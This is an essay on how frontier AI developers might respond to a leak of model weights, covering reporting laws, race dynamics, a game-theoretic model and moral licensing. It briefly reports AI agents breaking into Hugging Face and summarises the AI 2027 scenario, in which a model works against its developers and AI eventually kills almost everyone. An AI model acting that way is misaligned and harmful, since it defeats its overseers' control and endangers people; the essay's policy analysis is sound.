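California law requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If they change the framework significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. A developer could therefore drop its filters after a leak by amending its framework, but it would have to explain the change publicly.

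This duty applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no competitor clause, and under it OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It covers harms starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. A company could therefore follow the competitor clause in one framework and still violate the framework that California can enforce.

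### A leak in February 2027

Suppose somebody posts the weights of a very large model on 1 February 2027, while its developer is still selling it with filters. The model could help a novice make a known biological weapon and is also very good at hacking. The next day, the developer confirms privately that the file is genuine. Nobody has been hurt yet.

If the developer signed the EU Code, it has to report to the AI Office by 7 February. It doesn't have to file an incident report with California or New York. On 10 March, it learns that criminals have used a copy of the model to shut down a German hospital's computers, and that a patient died as a result. New York's deadline is now 13 March and California's is 25 March. The Code allows ten days for an incident involving a death, so the developer has to send the AI Office a further report by 20 March. The developer might argue that the criminals,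 not the theft, caused the death, and neither state's definition makes clear how direct the connection between the theft and the death has to be.

The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It isn't obvious when a public leak counts as resolved. The developer might have to send updates for years, or it might declare the incident resolved once it had fixed its own security flaw.

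Under the company frameworks, the filters would stay in place, at least at first. If the developer were OpenAI, the competitor clause wouldn't apply, because no rival would have released anything. If it were Anthropic, its promise to maintain protections against biological misuse would still hold, but its policy has no equivalent promise for hacking. The leak alone wouldn't require Anthropic to publish a new risk analysis. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and its policy requires extra ones only for new models that are more capable or more dangerous than those it has already analysed.

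These texts don't cover many of the most important decisions in those first weeks. Suppose the developer had been giving the model's unfiltered version to 50 vetted organisations and planned to add 150 more in April. None of the texts covers whether it should bring them in at once, or how much vetting to skip. The reporting rules also don't settle whether it should publicly confirm that the file is real. The developer might already have a list of unpatched flaws that the model found in other people's software. Neither the two states' laws nor the Code's reporting rules require it to send that list to the people who can fix them, as the NSA did when it told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue before the exploit became public.

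## Whether a leak justifies building faster

After a leak, a developer has to decide what to do with the model it lost and how fast to build the next one. These decisions need different arguments, though "it's out, so there's no point in holding back" can seem to settle both. The case for releasing the leaked model is that would-be misusers already have it, so a release adds little harm. Nobody outside the company has the next model yet, so the same reasoning doesn't show that building it sooner is harmless. The case for building faster is that the theft has helped a rival and the developer wants to stay ahead.

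### The case for speed

A developer with a lead can use some of it for safety work. If its nearest rival is nine months behind, it can test a new model for three months and still be first. But leads in AI are short. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A Chinese company that got hold of the best American model could close much of that gap at once, and the American developer would have less time to test its next model.

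Another argument for speed is that a company in the lead can better influence its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, tries to make other companies more careful. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks such pressure works best when it comes from the leading company. If he is right, a theft that ends a careful company's lead could also make other companies' models less safe.

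In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley makes the related argument that a careful company shouldn't stop on its own if AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when that company builds it and 60% when somebody else does.

Those figures are a reason to stay in the race, but they don't show that the company should speed up. Suppose it has a 70% chance of finishing first at its present pace. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. If rushing raised its chance of finishing first to 90%, the overall chance would improve only if the chance of a good outcome when the company wins, now 80%, stayed above about 76%. Skipping much of its testing could easily lower that chance by more than four percentage points.

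Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these concessions weaken the case for leading, because a company that races to get ahead makes the others race too. A developer that speeds up after a theft would put the same pressure on competitors that had no part in it.

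### What the thief still lacks

A thief gets a copy of the model as it was when it was stolen. Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture but very little about how the company trained it, unless the training data included the company's internal documents. To build a better model, the thief also needs training methods, engineers and chips, and stealing the weights doesn't provide more chips. Anthropic, which argues that democracies must lead in AI, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have much more of it.

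This reply is weaker if the stolen model is itself good at AI research. Banerjee gives the example of a model that its developer uses only internally and that makes the developer's research five times faster. A thief could use it the same way, so even one copy could help a lagging country overtake the leader.

Today's models can already help with AI research. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers credited much of the gain to AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A thief with fewer chips would probably gain less from a stolen model, because they could run fewer of the experiments it proposed.

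The more a model speeds up research, the worse it would also be for the developer to lose the next one. Until the developer knows how the thief got in, it has to assume that the thief can get in again. Training a better model on the same systems might just give the thief a better model to steal. People who think the race is decisive also have reason to worry about theft. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that AI companies should defend themselves against foreign spies because superintelligence will decide military competition between countries.

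### A nine-month lead cut to three

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a rival, and the rival steals the developer's best model and gets it running. The developer finished that model three months ago and has been working on a successor since, so its lead shrinks to three months. The successor needs six more months of work. The developer can continue at full speed or first pause for two months to secure its systems.

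A rival with as many chips and engineers as the developer would need nine months to get from the stolen model to one as good as the successor, and a rival working at half the developer's speed would need 18 months.

| | Successor ready | Lead over an equally fast rival | Lead over a rival at half speed | Lead if the rival steals the successor at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Month 6 | 3 months | 12 months | None |
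| Secure first | Month 8 | 1 month | 10 months | None |

Now suppose the rival has a 60% chance of stealing the successor if the developer races, and a 10% chance if it secures its systems first. Against the slower rival, the expected lead is 4.8 months (0.4 × 12) if the developer races and 9 months (0.9 × 10) if it secures its systems first. Against the equally fast rival, racing gives a slightly longer expected lead, 1.2 months rather than 0.9. Even then, the developer should pause if it can cut the risk as much in less than about 1.7 months.

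The example probably exaggerates how much security work slows development, since engineers can secure a data centre while researchers keep designing the next model. But it may also exaggerate how much security can improve in two months. Dean (2025) estimates in *Security Forecast* that a company would need about 12 months, with its government's help, to get from the third of RAND's five security levels to the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable states. A developer with a three-month lead can't wait that long, so it would have to make the quickest improvements first, such as limiting how fast data can leave the building, and accept some risk from the best spies.

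The example also treats a longer lead as good in itself. A developer that skips its safety tests to protect a three-month lead, and again to extend it, never gets the safety that was supposed to justify the lead.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, includes a theft like this one. In 2026, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed at which the company finds better training methods. OpenBrain decides that Agent-2 is too dangerous to release and uses it internally.

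Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February, and OpenBrain notices almost immediately. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 off the market but races ahead, building Agent-3 within weeks.

By August, DeepCent has Agent-2 working but is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain alone has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind, and new limits on chip exports make the gap more likely to grow than shrink. It has also lost its last spy, so it must now train its own models.

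The theft therefore helps China less than its planners hoped, but it makes slowing down much harder for the Americans. In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them. Those who want to continue anyway argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

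The scenario is useful for showing how a two-month gap could become an argument against every later precaution, including the ones that matter most, but it is not evidence of what would happen after a real theft. The forecasters decided that the spies would succeed only once, and a second success would have changed the story. They also pushed their forecasts back by about a year and a half in July 2025.

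### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies the same pressure with a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

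Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to about s − Δ to catch up. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to try once the two are equal, which happens when

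s = Δ / e

The leader can't choose a safety level above its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams, without tempting the second team to overtake, so its safety falls in proportion as its lead shrinks. With e at 1, a lead of 0.9 gives a 10% chance of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.3, that chance rises to 70%. With e at 0.5, the same theft raises it from zero to 40%, so less hostile teams face much less risk after the same loss.

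Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster can increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give no risk if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when that capability is low, so the winner takes big risks only if all the teams are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are.

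A theft can therefore increase the danger by narrowing the gap. If the developer discovers the theft, the danger can increase further, because knowing that the gap has narrowed gives the developer a new reason to cut its precautions.

Letting rivals see each other's progress might calm a race, but inspectors could provide much of that reassurance without handing over the weights. A government that can't see how good its rival's models are may assume the worst and race harder, just as uncertainty about an enemy's missiles can drive an arms build-up. Armstrong and colleagues found something similar in part of their model of an AI race, where full information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and capability matters little. But a government that steals a model to find out how good it is also gains the model's capabilities, whereas counting an enemy's missiles doesn't add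 to its own arsenal.

The model also predicts what self-interested teams will do, which may differ from what they ought to do. It assumes that there is a single winner and that every precaution slows a team down. Security doesn't fit the second assumption well, because a developer that protects its weights gives up some speed but may keep a lead it would otherwise lose.

### A delay with no theft behind it

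In late 2026, Anthropic slowed down to improve its security before anyone was known to have stolen its weights. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned models could do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

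At the end of November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. ABC News adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety hasn't improved enough by January.

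Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the delay's effect, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. The group calculated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its models can still improve in other ways.

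Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Lifland wants far more than either measure, starting with a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

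Two or three days is disappointing for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly, but encouraging for a developer deciding whether it has time to secure its systems after a theft. If a company can postpone a training run by six weeks and lose only a few days of progress, securing its systems sets it back much less than the two months in the example above. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the benefit of better security, which would be large if it stopped somebody from stealing the next model.

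Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and was due to spend the time on later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

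### Does past caution make companies less careful?

A company that has withheld a dangerous model for months may feel it has done its part. If the model then leaks, the company may find it easier to justify no longer being cautious. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to do something wrong after doing something right.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the best-known experiments in 2001. Students who had been given the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a job in a male-dominated industry. In another experiment, students who had picked a woman or a Black candidate for one job were more likely to prefer a man or a white candidate for a second. Monin and Miller suggested that the first choice had given them "moral credentials", so that the second no longer looked like prejudice.

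In 2015, Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. This means the average person who had just done something good then behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

That estimate is probably too high. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were less likely to publish when they found nothing. Blanken and colleagues had failed three times to reproduce the result of a well-known experiment, in which people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity. Their largest attempt had 940 participants. In 2019, Jan Urban and colleagues also failed three times to confirm that people cheat more after buying environmentally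 friendly products.

The same year, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott used two statistical methods to correct for the missing studies. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other −0.05, which is practically zero. The two methods make different assumptions about which studies go missing, so the size of the true effect remained uncertain.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues covered 111 experiments with 19,335 participants and found a small overall effect of 0.18. The effect was 0.61 when somebody had watched the participants do the good deed, but only 0.14 when nobody had. Rotella and colleagues concluded that licensing is mainly about reputation. People who have been seen to behave well can risk looking a little worse. This is hard to reconcile with one of Monin and Miller's experiments, in which the effect appeared even though the audience for the second choice knew nothing about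 the first.

If licensing depends on reputation, a frontier developer might be more prone to it than most people, since it announces its precautions publicly. But no study appears to have tested AI developers, and most of the experiments involved individuals making small choices within an hour. The closest evidence about companies is a 2013 study of 49 large American firms by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, which found that firms that had done more for social causes later tended to behave more irresponsibly. That is a correlation in a small sample, and the firms' decisions had little in common with deciding whether to train a dangerous model.

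Besides moral licensing, a leak could weaken a company's resolve because it is a failure that may make past caution seem wasted. In a 1975 experiment by Peter Herman and Deborah Mack, dieters who had been made to drink a milkshake went on to eat more ice cream than dieters who hadn't. Herman and Janet Polivy later called this the "what-the-hell effect". The dieters seem to have felt that the day was already ruined, although the ice cream had as many calories as before. A developer whose weights have just leaked is in a similar position, and it can make the same mistake by treating its next model as if it had leaked too.

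A developer may also drop a restraint because the leak has removed the reason for it. If criminals can run a leaked model, making hospitals wait three months for access no longer protects anybody, so changing the schedule is sound. An outsider who hears only that a company abandoned a precaution after a leak can't tell whether it did so for this reason.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

Outsiders can still test the argument a company gives, and so can the company's own staff:

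- **Which restraint does it want to drop?** "Attackers can run this model, so we should give it to power companies this week" concerns one decision and one group of people. "The technology is out there" could justify anything from wider access to a faster training run, so it doesn't justify any of them in particular.
- **Would the company have accepted the argument before the leak?** It could write down in advance what it would do if a rival were only three months behind. If it would have kept its safety tests when a rival caught up through honest work, it needs to explain why a theft is different.
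- **Does the leak ever lead it to be more careful?** A theft is also evidence of bad security, and a leaked copy helps attackers study the hosted model. A company that responds to these facts only by releasing more and building faster is probably ignoring some of them.
- **What would change its mind?** A company that speeds up because of an upload like numbat should be prepared to slow down again if the file turns out to be fake.
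- **Who checked the argument?** People whose pay depends on the next launch are poorly placed to judge it. A board or outside evaluator with access to the evidence can ask how many misusers have a working copy, or how quickly the rival can really build on what it stole.

A company with a selfish motive can have good evidence, so an argument that fails one of these checks can still be right. Even if an argument for speed passes them all, the developer still has to show that it can protect the new model.
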